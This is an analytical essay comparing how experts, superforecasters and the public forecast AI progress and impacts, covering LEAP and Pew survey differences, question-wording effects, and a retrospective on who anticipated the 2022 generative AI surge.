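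One possible reason for the agreement on electricity is that forecasters could look up published projections. Many cited them, including a Boston Consulting Group projection that data centres will use 7.5% of US electricity in 2030. That figure covers all data centres, and AI runs in only part of them, so a forecast of 7% for AI alone implies considerably more electricity use. If some panellists missed this difference, experts and the public may have made the same mistake.

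The public sometimes expected more of AI than experts did. In one question, panellists predicted what share of LEAP's experts would, in 2030, call each of several weaknesses a serious limitation of the best AI systems. Experts expected about half of their colleagues to name metacognition (a system's knowledge of what it does and doesn't know), generalization to unfamiliar tasks and physical embodiment, but only 20% to name memory. The public's medians all fell between 25% and 35%. The public seems to have been unable to tell a hard problem from an easier one, rather than optimistic, since a person with no view on any of the weaknesses would answer in much the same way.

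Something similar may explain the answers on the speed of progress. The public expected on average that 26% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030, slightly more than the 23% that experts expected. In that scenario, AI writes prizewinning novels and develops new cures for cancer. Someone who had no idea would give each of the three scenarios 33%, and the public's answer is a little closer to that than the experts' is.

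### The reasons forecasters wrote

Murphy and colleagues grouped the written reasons by whether the forecast was high or low, and quoted mainly experts. The reasons therefore show what panelists disagree about, but they don't directly explain why the public's forecasts are lower.

On AI's overall impact, those with high forecasts argued that earlier inventions extended human muscle or spread information, whereas AI adds to intelligence itself and may come to surpass it. They also expected AI to speed up its own improvement. Those with low forecasts replied that growth in nature starts fast and then levels off, and that regulation and physical limits make it hard to turn a clever system into a better life for the average citizen. One expert gave an economic argument that if AI speeds up most steps of a job, the steps it can't do hold up the rest, just as a blockage in the Suez Canal costs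 more when world trade is larger. For this reason, someone can accept every forecast about AI's abilities and still give a low answer on the impact scale.

Forecasters disagreed about drugs partly over biology and partly over what "AI-discovered" means. Those with high numbers pointed out that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. Others answered that the advantage disappeared in Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, and that approval takes more than ten years anyway. Many of the high forecasts also relied on a broad reading of "AI-discovered". If every drug company uses AI as a standard tool by 2040, nearly every new drug might count. Forecasters with low numbers asked whether old statistical methods would qualify. Some of the gap between 15% and 45% could therefore disappear once the institute decides what counts, and that wouldn't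 show that any group was right about medicine.

The question on scientific papers has a similar problem. It relies on abstracts to count AI-engaged papers, so a person who expects almost universal use of AI could still give a very low number. People with high forecasts relied on the trend, since the share of AI-engaged papers had roughly tripled in all three fields between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Some people with low forecasts doubted that researchers would trust a system that produces false information. Others expected AI to become so ordinary that authors would stop mentioning it in their abstracts, as they no longer mention using a computer.

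Forecasters disagreed about whether more efficient chips would reduce AI's demand for electricity or encourage people to use more AI, and whether investors would lose patience first. A few of the low forecasts were based on the possibility that electric cars would push up total electricity consumption, which could keep AI's share flat even as it used more power.

### Who moved between 2025 and 2026

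The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question on AI's place on Silver's scale in its eighth survey wave, in April and May 2026. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability that person gave each one. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average expected levels for people who answered both times.

| Group | Wave 1, mid-2025 | Wave 8, spring 2026 | Change |
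|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In 2025 the superforecasters were about midway between the public and the experts. Over the next nine months they moved the most of the three groups and ended close to the experts, cutting the distance by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The public hardly moved, so its distance from the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

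Individual answers moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The change is clearer in the level that each person thought most likely. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. The share of experts choosing the century level rose from 38% to 53%.

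Readiness to revise is one of the habits credited for superforecasters' success in geopolitics. Because the question is about 2040, we can't yet tell whether they were right to revise here or whether the public was wrong not to. But since they have revised, the first three waves' finding that superforecasters expect less from AI than experts do may no longer hold, as it relies on answers from 2025.

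In the same wave, superforecasters expected, if anything, slightly faster progress than the experts did. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which it defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all desk work in every sector, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Both groups gave an 80% chance of this by 2100. If it happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete long software tasks sooner than the experts did, and the public expected this much later than either group.

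### Other questions from the later waves

Published answers from all three groups exist for several other questions asked since late 2025. The figures in the table are medians, except for those that are shares of people.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2030, in gigawatts (wave 4) | 83 | 92 | 86 |
| Year by whose end there is an even chance of three companies with five or fewer staff each being worth $10 billion (wave 4) | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
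| Share of people expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years (wave 8) | 42% | 58% | 70% |
| Share of people expecting AI to make humans better at solving problems (wave 8) | 49% | 73% | 70% |
| Share of people expecting AI to make humans worse at forming meaningful relationships (wave 8) | 67% | 68% | 51% |
| Probability of a major harm event caused by AI by 2050 (wave 9) | 35% | 62% | 70% |

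The results on data centres were much like those on electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows that all three medians lie within the International Energy Agency's projection of 62 to 108 gigawatts, and the public's is only 10% below the experts'. The public expected tiny companies with enormous valuations soonest. Such companies were in the news, but each group's forecast is only a year from the next, and all three gave a 5% chance of the milestone being reached by the end of 2027.

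When asked about AI's effect on the country, LEAP's experts were almost exactly as positive as Pew's (58% and 56%), but LEAP's public was far more positive than Pew's (42%, compared with 17% in 2024 and 16% in early 2026). Differences in the answer options may explain part of this, but they would have to affect the public without affecting the experts. More likely, people who enjoy long online forecasting studies think better of AI than other people do, even after weighting by age, education and party. If they also expect more from AI, the true gap between experts' and the public's expectations is wider than LEAP's figures suggest.

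The widest percentage gap in the table is on the probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median forecasts of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, collected in May and June 2026. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

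That seems to contradict Pew's finding that a larger share of the public than of experts thought major harm to humans very likely. But the questions differ in two ways. Pew didn't define "major harm", and an expert who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can still expect a single accident that kills 50 people at some point in 25 years. Pew also reported the share of people who held a view, while LEAP reported a median probability, which can stay low even if a third of the public is seriously alarmed. On LEAP's question, which described a concrete event with a low threshold, the public was the least worried group.

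In June and July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts under different assumptions about how fast AI progresses until 2030. This helps show whether a low forecast means that AI will advance slowly or that it will advance quickly but change little. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public and the superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but in both groups the difference was smaller. So even when all three groups assume the same pace of AI progress, experts expect it to have a larger effect, at least on these diseases. Many forecasters wrote that these diseases persist more because of poverty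 and weak health systems than because of a shortage of new treatments.

The groups largely agreed about happiness. People around the world rate their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. Forecasters noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had changed the average much.

In 2026, Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's organisers, and co-authors carried out a separate study of AI's economic effects. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Agreement between groups would mean something slightly different here than in LEAP. LEAP surveyed more than three times as many members of the public, so the sampling error on the public's answers is nearly twice as large here, and the study could miss a gap that LEAP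 would detect. Economic growth and employment also have decades of official statistics, so experts and laypeople can start from the same trend, which they can't do for the share of drugs that AI discovers.

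## Matching questions from different surveys

The members of the public LEAP surveyed were far more hopeful than those Pew surveyed about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, although the experts in the two surveys gave nearly the same answers. Pew asked in 2024 and LEAP in spring 2026, but the difference must come from how the two organisations ran their surveys or whom they reached, because Pew's later surveys show no comparable rise in public confidence. Treating the two results as a trend would wrongly suggest that the public more than doubled its confidence in AI in under two years and closed most of the gap with the experts.

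### What to check before comparing

Two surveys that seem to ask the same question can differ in their sample, wording, definition of the milestone, deadline, answer format and background information, as well as in when people answer and whether they can choose "not sure".

The relevant date for matching questions is when people answered, not when the results were published. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from October 2025 to February 2026, so even two people in the same survey may have had different AI systems in mind.

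Different deadlines sometimes allow a rough conversion. If the chance of an event is the same every year, a probability p over T years becomes

1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

over t years. A 20% chance within 20 years is then worth 10.6% within ten. But few people think an AI milestone is equally likely every year. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily will put most of the 20% in the later years, and would give less than 10.6% for the first ten.

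A "not sure" option removes people from the forecast. Pew offers one, and a third of the public chose it when asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. LEAP asks for a number in its forecasting questions, so its medians include guesses from people who might have told Pew they didn't know. Some of them probably enter 50% or stay close to any figure they are shown. LEAP's panellists usually see the latest measured value before they forecast, which helps those who don't know it but also pulls guesses towards it. Members of the public who see such a figure will probably give forecasts closer to the experts' than those who don't.

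### Why LEAP's public looks more hopeful than Pew's

The Pew figures below come from McClain and colleagues and the LEAP figures from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| | Pew, 2024 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public sample | Drawn at random from home addresses | Volunteers, mostly from earlier studies by the institute |
| AI experts | Authors and speakers at AI conferences | Computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists |
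| When they answered | August to October | 20 April to 11 May |
| Public expecting a positive effect | 17% | 42% |
| Experts expecting a positive effect | 56% | 57.5% |
| Gap in points | 39 | 15.5 |

Chance can't explain a 25-point difference between the two public samples. About 700 members of the public answered LEAP's February 2026 survey, so a figure of 42% has a sampling error of about four points, or somewhat more after weighting.

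The survey dates can't explain the difference either. Pew still found only 16% in February 2026, using a slightly reworded question. For both surveys to be right about the same population, the share would have had to jump by 26 points in about two months, after barely moving in a year and a half.

An imbalance in age, sex or education is also unlikely to explain the gap. LEAP weights for these traits, and the groups that Pew reports don't differ enough to account for it. Men were more positive than women in Pew's public sample, but only 22% of men expected a positive effect, so even an all-male sample would have fallen 20 points short of LEAP's figure.

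The difference in answer options is harder to rule out as an explanation. Pew let people say "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". Subtracting the positive and negative answers from 100% leaves 48% of its public and 29% of its experts who took neither side. If LEAP offered no such options, and those people split in the same proportions as everyone else, the positive share would be 17/(17 + 35), or 33%, among the public and 56/(56 + 15), or 79%, among the experts. That would explain 16 of the 25 points between the surveys for the public, but it would put the experts more than 20 points above LEAP's figure. For the options alone to explain both LEAP figures, about half of the uncommitted public would have to answer positively, but only one in twenty of the uncommitted experts.

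Another possibility is that LEAP's public likes AI more. They volunteered for forecasting research and kept answering surveys about AI for months, and people who enjoy forecasting may also tend to think well of technology. LEAP's superforecasters offer some evidence of this, since 70% of them expected a positive effect, a larger share than among the AI experts. Members of the public don't seem to have come to think more highly of AI by taking the surveys, at least not about its importance, because their view of how much AI will matter by 2040 hardly changed between LEAP's first and eighth waves.

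But LEAP's public was more hopeful than Pew's on one question and gloomier on another. In LEAP, 49% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 29% of adults in Pew's June 2025 survey. LEAP's public was also more likely to think AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, by 67% to 50%. LEAP's sample seems to have fewer undecided people, not just more enthusiasts.

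The most plausible explanation is that some of the 25 points come from people who would have stayed neutral in Pew's survey but took a side in LEAP's, and the rest from volunteers who think better of AI. The published figures don't show how many LEAP panellists answered neutrally, or whether people were less neutral because of the answer options or because of who they were, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed. If fewer neutral answers raised the public's figure, they should have raised the experts' too, but the expert figures in the two surveys are close, at 56% and 57.5%. LEAP's experts may be less positive than Pew's to begin with, since half of LEAP's expert figure comes from economists and policy specialists, but the close match would then be a coincidence.

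The institute could test how much of the gap comes from wording and how much from recruitment by giving a random half of its public panel Pew's exact question and options, and the other half its own. Any difference between the halves would be due to wording, and any remaining gap between the first half and Pew's result would be due mostly to recruitment. Until someone does this, Pew's 17% is the better estimate of how many Americans expect a positive effect, because it comes from a random sample.

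### How wording moves AI researchers' dates

Question wording affects even experts' answers. AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences several times since 2016, tests for this effect by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen respondents.

One version fixes the probability and asks for the year, for example the year by which there is a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", while the other fixes the year and asks for the probability. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%, though it would have been about 50% if both versions measured the same belief. The researchers were split at random, so the two groups can't have differed much in what they believed. Fixing the year makes the milestone seem further off, and the choice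 of version can shift the date by the ten to fifteen years mentioned earlier. AI Impacts had found the same pattern among paid online workers, so it isn't limited to researchers.

Nobody knows which version comes closer to what people think. Perhaps people asked for a year start from the near future and stop at the first date that sounds reasonable, while those asked for a probability start by doubting that the milestone will happen. AI Impacts combines both versions in its headline dates, so results from a survey that uses only one aren't directly comparable with those dates.

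The definition of a milestone affects forecasts far more. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Yet researchers surveyed in 2016 put full automation more than 70 years later than high-level machine intelligence. The gap was about 100 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey.

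Slow adoption by employers should not explain the gap, because the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. But the respondents who were asked about full automation had first considered several particular occupations, which may have brought to mind jobs that seem hard to automate. The gap is also much smaller, only ten years, at the 10% level. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. The 10% dates are therefore a steadier guide than the 50% dates to how soon AI researchers think a drastic change is possible.

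Some forecast dates also assume that the milestone will happen. LEAP's median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence, close to the 2047 that AI Impacts found for high-level machine intelligence. But LEAP's panellists named a year on the assumption that it happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50/80). The Forecasting Research Institute reports conditional chances of 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so a straight line between those points gives about 2057. This widens the gap between the surveys from three years to about ten. LEAP's later date is odd because its definition is easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work and asks for 90% of tasks instead of all of them. The two surveys also reached different kinds of experts nearly three years apart, and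 any of these differences may be responsible for the gap.

### Very small probabilities

The largest wording effect comes from a study of the public that Ezra Karger described in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview about the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred people, recruited through Prolific, for the chance that humanity will die out by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts, and Karger's first thought was that the institute could have asked random people online instead of running the tournament.

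The researchers then went back to the same people with eight or ten examples of rare events and their actual probabilities, and asked again.

| Event by 2100 | Without examples | With examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Nobody had learned anything new about AI between the two answers. Karger thinks many people who say 2% mean only "very unlikely" and don't feel the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He gives a similar example from an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

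However, the lower numbers may not be people's true beliefs. In a follow-up that removed the rarest event from the list, several people chose whichever probability was now the lowest. They may have meant "as unlikely as possible", in which case their answers depended on the lowest option listed. The experiment shows that neither figure reliably measures what people believe, but it doesn't show which is closer.

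This can reverse a comparison between groups. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. Compared with them, the public looks about five times as worried when asked without examples, but more than 100,000 times less worried when given examples. The superforecasters and the experts had not seen the list of examples at the time of the interview, so nobody could say how far their numbers would have fallen, and they may be just as sensitive to it as the public.

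Scoring wouldn't help much either. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and a forecast of one in 30 million gets practically zero, a difference that is tiny compared with the errors on other questions. The log score separates them sharply only if the event does happen, with penalties of 3.9 and 17.2, and after an extinction nobody would be left to calculate them. Karger proposes practising on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, to find out which way of asking gets people closest to the truth.

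Most AI milestones have probabilities well above one in a thousand, and people understand probabilities of that size better. So the experiment is mainly a reason for caution about forecasts of catastrophes and of any milestone that a group considers nearly impossible.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The first version of the LEAP paper presented forecasts of a vote share as probabilities, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question, in which experts predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030.

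To see how far apart a vote share and a probability can be, write p for a panellist's probability that progress will really be rapid, a for the share of the panel she expects to say "rapid" if it is, and b for the share she expects to say so even if it isn't. Her average expectation for the vote is

s = pa + (1 − p)b.

If a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens (a) and 10% to see it if it doesn't (b), then her answer, s, is 24%. Another panellist who gives it only a 10% chance and expects the panel to be less accurate, with a at 60% and b at 20%, would also answer 24%. The vote share would equal the probability only if everyone expected the panel to be unanimous and right.

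The best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the squared error, so the panellist in the first example should say 24%. If it penalised the absolute error, she should say 10%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the vote will come out at 10%.

Few people will have worked this out during a long survey. Critics argued that many panellists had probably just given their own probability of rapid progress, or the probability that "rapid" would get the most votes. The descriptions of the three scenarios ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. The institute's researchers confused the versions when they wrote up the results, so members of the public could surely have confused them when answering.

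The institute accepted the point and corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". But it defended the design, arguing that a forecast of the vote can be scored by counting votes, whereas nobody can measure in 2030 which scenario came true. It said that asking about colleagues also separates what a stubborn panellist thinks from what she expects the others to conclude, and that the paper's main findings are based on many other questions.

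That last defence is fair, since this was one question out of 18. But even with the description corrected, the answers are still a mixture of at least two things in unknown proportions. We therefore can't infer who expects faster progress from the small difference between the experts' 23% and the public's 26%. The critics proposed asking each panellist for both her own probability and her forecast of the vote. This would take little extra effort, and only the forecast of the vote would need a score.

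Another objection in the same critique is that even the "slow" scenario describes a good deal of progress. In it, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Anyone who expected less progress than that had to count that as "slow" too, so readers can't tell from the answers who had mild doubts and who thought AI had stalled.

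### Comparisons that hold up

Some comparisons are still valid despite all these differences, such as the direction of a large gap. Experts were more positive than the public in both surveys, although the gap was 39 points in Pew's and 15.5 in LEAP's. Ranking a single group's answers to different questions is also fairly safe, because the same people answered every question under the same conditions. Both public samples were more pessimistic about relationships than about problem-solving, even though their percentages were far apart.

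Small differences in rank are less reliable. In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the survey that Karger and colleagues had used to study AI's economic effects, so two separate samples answered nearly the same questions.

| Median forecast | Economic study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| "Rapid" progress, economists | 10% | 20% |
| "Rapid" progress, superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
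| "Rapid" progress, public | 19% | 20% |
| Yearly US economic growth to 2030, economists | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly US economic growth to 2030, superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly US economic growth to 2030, public | 2.4% | 2.5% |

In the economic study, the public expected rapid progress more than economists did, while in LEAP the two groups expected it equally. Differences in who took part or when they answered could explain this, and anyone who read only one of the surveys would have been too sure of the ranking. The forecasts of economic growth hardly differed, probably because everyone could start from the same official statistics. When forecasters share a starting point like this, even the numbers from one survey can apply to another. The two public samples also agreed closely on rapid progress, but both consisted of online volunteers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what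 a random sample would have answered.

Changes over time are easiest to trust when the same panel members answer the same question twice. The institute compared LEAP's first and eighth waves this way, using only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both. Otherwise, a group can seem to change its mind merely because its doubters stopped answering. Pew's finding that the share of respondents expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% is nearly as reliable, because the wording was identical and the samples were large, although not all the same people answered both times.

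Other comparisons need an experiment or a conversion first. Percentages of people, probabilities and forecasts of votes are not interchangeable. The size of a gap can't be compared directly across surveys if their samples or answer options differ, so the Pew and LEAP results together are not evidence that the public has moved closer to the experts. A date for "every task" also can't be compared directly with a date for "every job", even when the same researchers gave both on the same day.

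## Checking who expected the generative AI surge of 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Only forecasts recorded before that date can show who expected the surge in generative AI, because many people say in hindsight that they did. Forecasters had two separate things to predict, that language and image models would reach certain abilities by 2022 or 2023, such as writing a good school essay or solving competition mathematics, and that a general chatbot would become a mass product. Someone could be right about the abilities without foreseeing the product, because a lab can build a capable model and never sell it.

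The main surveys and contests from before ChatGPT included no question about when millions of people would be talking to a chatbot, so no group has a record of predicting this. AI Impacts asked researchers when a leading lab could do a task and told them to ignore whether it would choose to. A contest set up by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, covered AI test scores. Pollsters asked the public about human-level AI, jobs and driverless cars.

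### What researchers expected in 2016

AI Impacts ran its first survey in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 authors from two leading machine learning conferences. Besides human-level AI, AI Impacts asked about 32 narrower milestones, putting each to a few dozen respondents. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it tried.

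Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve F_i(t) to them, which is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone being feasible within t years. They then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) × Σ F_i(t).

The median date is when F(t) reaches one half, not the middle respondent's date. A minority who expect a very long wait can make the median later.

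Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, judged in February 2023 which of the 32 milestones AI had publicly reached. The table gives his verdicts on the 16 that involve language, code, music or video, next to the median dates forecast in 2016.

| Milestone | Median date in the 2016 survey | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2023 | Yes |
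| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Yes |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Yes |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | No |
| Match a telephone banking operator | 2024 | No |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | No |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | Yes |
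| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | Yes |
| Translate speech in a new language after training on subtitled films | 2026 | No |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | Yes |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 2027 | No |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2027 | No |
| Make a realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | Yes |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual text | 2033 | No |
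| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2049 | No |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, and Levermore thought the true total for all 32 milestones could be between 7 and 15. He counted only what labs had disclosed, and he later declined to add GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Excluding GPT-4 matters most for the essay. If GPT-4 was the first system to pass, the median of 2026 was three years late, but that median combines two question formats. Levermore used only the answers of people who had to name a year, and their median for the essay was seven years, or 2023.

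The researchers did well over the whole list. Levermore estimates that they expected AI to reach about nine milestones by his cut-off, and says it had reached ten. He gives them a Brier score of 0.21, and found that multiplying or dividing all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 made the score worse. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, goes further and credits the 352 researchers with predicting an AI revolution that nobody else foresaw.

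That is too generous, because the researchers were wrong about which abilities would come first. They gave dates by which they thought each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Drawing straight lines between those dates gives a rough probability that AI would reach each milestone by Levermore's cut-off, 5.5 years after the survey. For the sixteen milestones in the table, the probabilities add up to an expected 3.4 milestones, but AI reached seven. For the other sixteen, which are mostly about games, robots, mathematics and recognising objects, the expected number was 5.8, but AI reached three. These errors offset each other, so the expected total of 9.2 was close to the actual total of ten. The researchers had given at least even odds that AI would by then beat the best StarCraft players, win at Angry Birds, learn Atari games in twenty minutes and fold laundry, but by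 Levermore's account it had done none of these.

The Brier score is also less impressive than it looks. A forecast of 29% for every milestone, which adds up to the nine or so that researchers expected, would have scored 0.22, almost as good. Levermore points out that the researchers must have known something about the order, since shuffling their dates among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31. But that test is easy to pass, because shuffling attaches their most confident forecasts to the wrong milestones. In the researchers' defence, his method rounds most of their probabilities down to 10%, which worsens their score whenever AI reached the milestone.

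AI Impacts also asked about each task separately. It didn't ask whether a single model would write code, answer questions and draft essays, so even a perfect score would not have shown that anyone expected a general chatbot.

### The same researchers' field in 2022 and 2023

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers predicted earlier dates for several near-term milestones than in a survey several years before. The predicted date for human-level AI had hardly changed, at 2060. The team had reworded many of the questions, so it is hard to say how much of the shift was real.

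AI Impacts repeated its survey questions in the summer of 2022. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) records 738 responses, the last received on 3 August, less than four months before ChatGPT's release. If researchers had expected a surge, their predicted dates should have moved sharply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the three surveys.

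| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, three of the four dates moved later and the other moved by one year. The 10% dates are the most informative because they show how seriously researchers took the possibility of very fast progress. Just before ChatGPT's release, researchers took it less seriously than they had in 2016. The date for simple Python code also slipped, from 2024 to about 2027, although Levermore counted that milestone as reached a few months later.

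A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's article, made the same complaint after looking through the 2022 data. Researchers had estimated that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. They gave a similar estimate for at least one milestone that AI had clearly reached already. The commenter concluded that the researchers had done well in 2016 only by luck.

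The averaging method partly explains this. Suppose 40% of respondents think a task is already feasible and the other 60% spread their expectations evenly over the next twenty years. The average probability that the task is feasible within t years is then F(t) = 0.4 + 0.6 × t/20, which reaches one half after 3.3 years. The median can therefore be a few years away even when a large minority knew that the task had been done. Still, respondents put most of the probability on later dates, although they had published at the field's main conferences the year before.

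By October 2023, respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. Of the 32 milestones that AI Impacts asked about in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year earlier. That is small compared with the 13-year shift for human-level AI, but a milestone expected in five years can move earlier by five years at most. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, which might have changed the result, but Grace and her co-authors found that respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest.

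In 2016, researchers correctly expected AI to manage many language tasks within about ten years. They did not expect it to manage these before games and laundry, and in mid-2022 they showed no sign of expecting anything unusual.

### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of deliberately misleading pictures. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays users for accurate predictions, and they gave full probability distributions. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $20 per person for each yearly question.

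| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Misleading pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On both language benchmarks, the result fell outside the range to which forecasters had given a 90% probability. The miss on MATH was partly due to timing, because Google published Minerva, the model that achieved the score, on the day of the deadline. Had it come out a day later, their 2022 forecast would have been much more accurate. But they had expected a score of only 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025, so Minerva almost reached their 2025 figure three years early.

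Perhaps forecasters made little effort for $20, and Hypermind's software did limit how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions. Neither explanation applies to Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record. Steinhardt paid the team about $2,500 for a separate forecast, which was entered through software without that limit. The MATH score reached by June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the team's distribution for 2026.

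The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and few people had yet tried to improve it, so forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. But scores on other benchmarks had jumped soon after release. On LAMBADA, an older test of language models, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A forecaster who had looked for such cases would have given more weight to a sudden jump on MATH.

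Steinhardt believed at the time that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly bold, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Nobody recorded the researchers' forecasts, though, so this is only his impression.

### The second year

Steinhardt also made his own forecasts for the next round. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares his forecasts of 17 July 2022 with the Metaculus crowd's from the same day and Hypermind's from mid-August. All three predicted scores for June 2023 and knew about Minerva, but ChatGPT had not yet been released.

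The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so he had expected slightly more. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Metaculus forecast slightly faster progress than Steinhardt, who judges that it did slightly better than he did. Hypermind had the best forecast of the three on MATH, with a narrower range that contained the result. On MMLU, however, its median forecast in July was 72.5%, and the result was again far outside its range. Steinhardt had pointed out then that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%.

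He ranks Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. He judged the two XPT groups against what Metaculus expected in 2023, not against results. He ranked Metaculus, himself and Hypermind on only two outcomes, and Hypermind would have come first if MATH had been the only benchmark.

Still, this is the best recorded case of anyone anticipating the abilities behind the surge. The Metaculus crowd gave reasonable odds to scores at GPT-4's level eleven months ahead, before ChatGPT existed, while AI Impacts' respondents were giving the same dates as in 2016 or later ones. The two groups answered different questions, so this doesn't prove that the crowd knew more. Metaculus users also had the advantage of answering just after Minerva, with a published warning that the previous forecasts had been far too low.

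Some people had better information than any of these groups. One participant in the Hypermind contest wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's article that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

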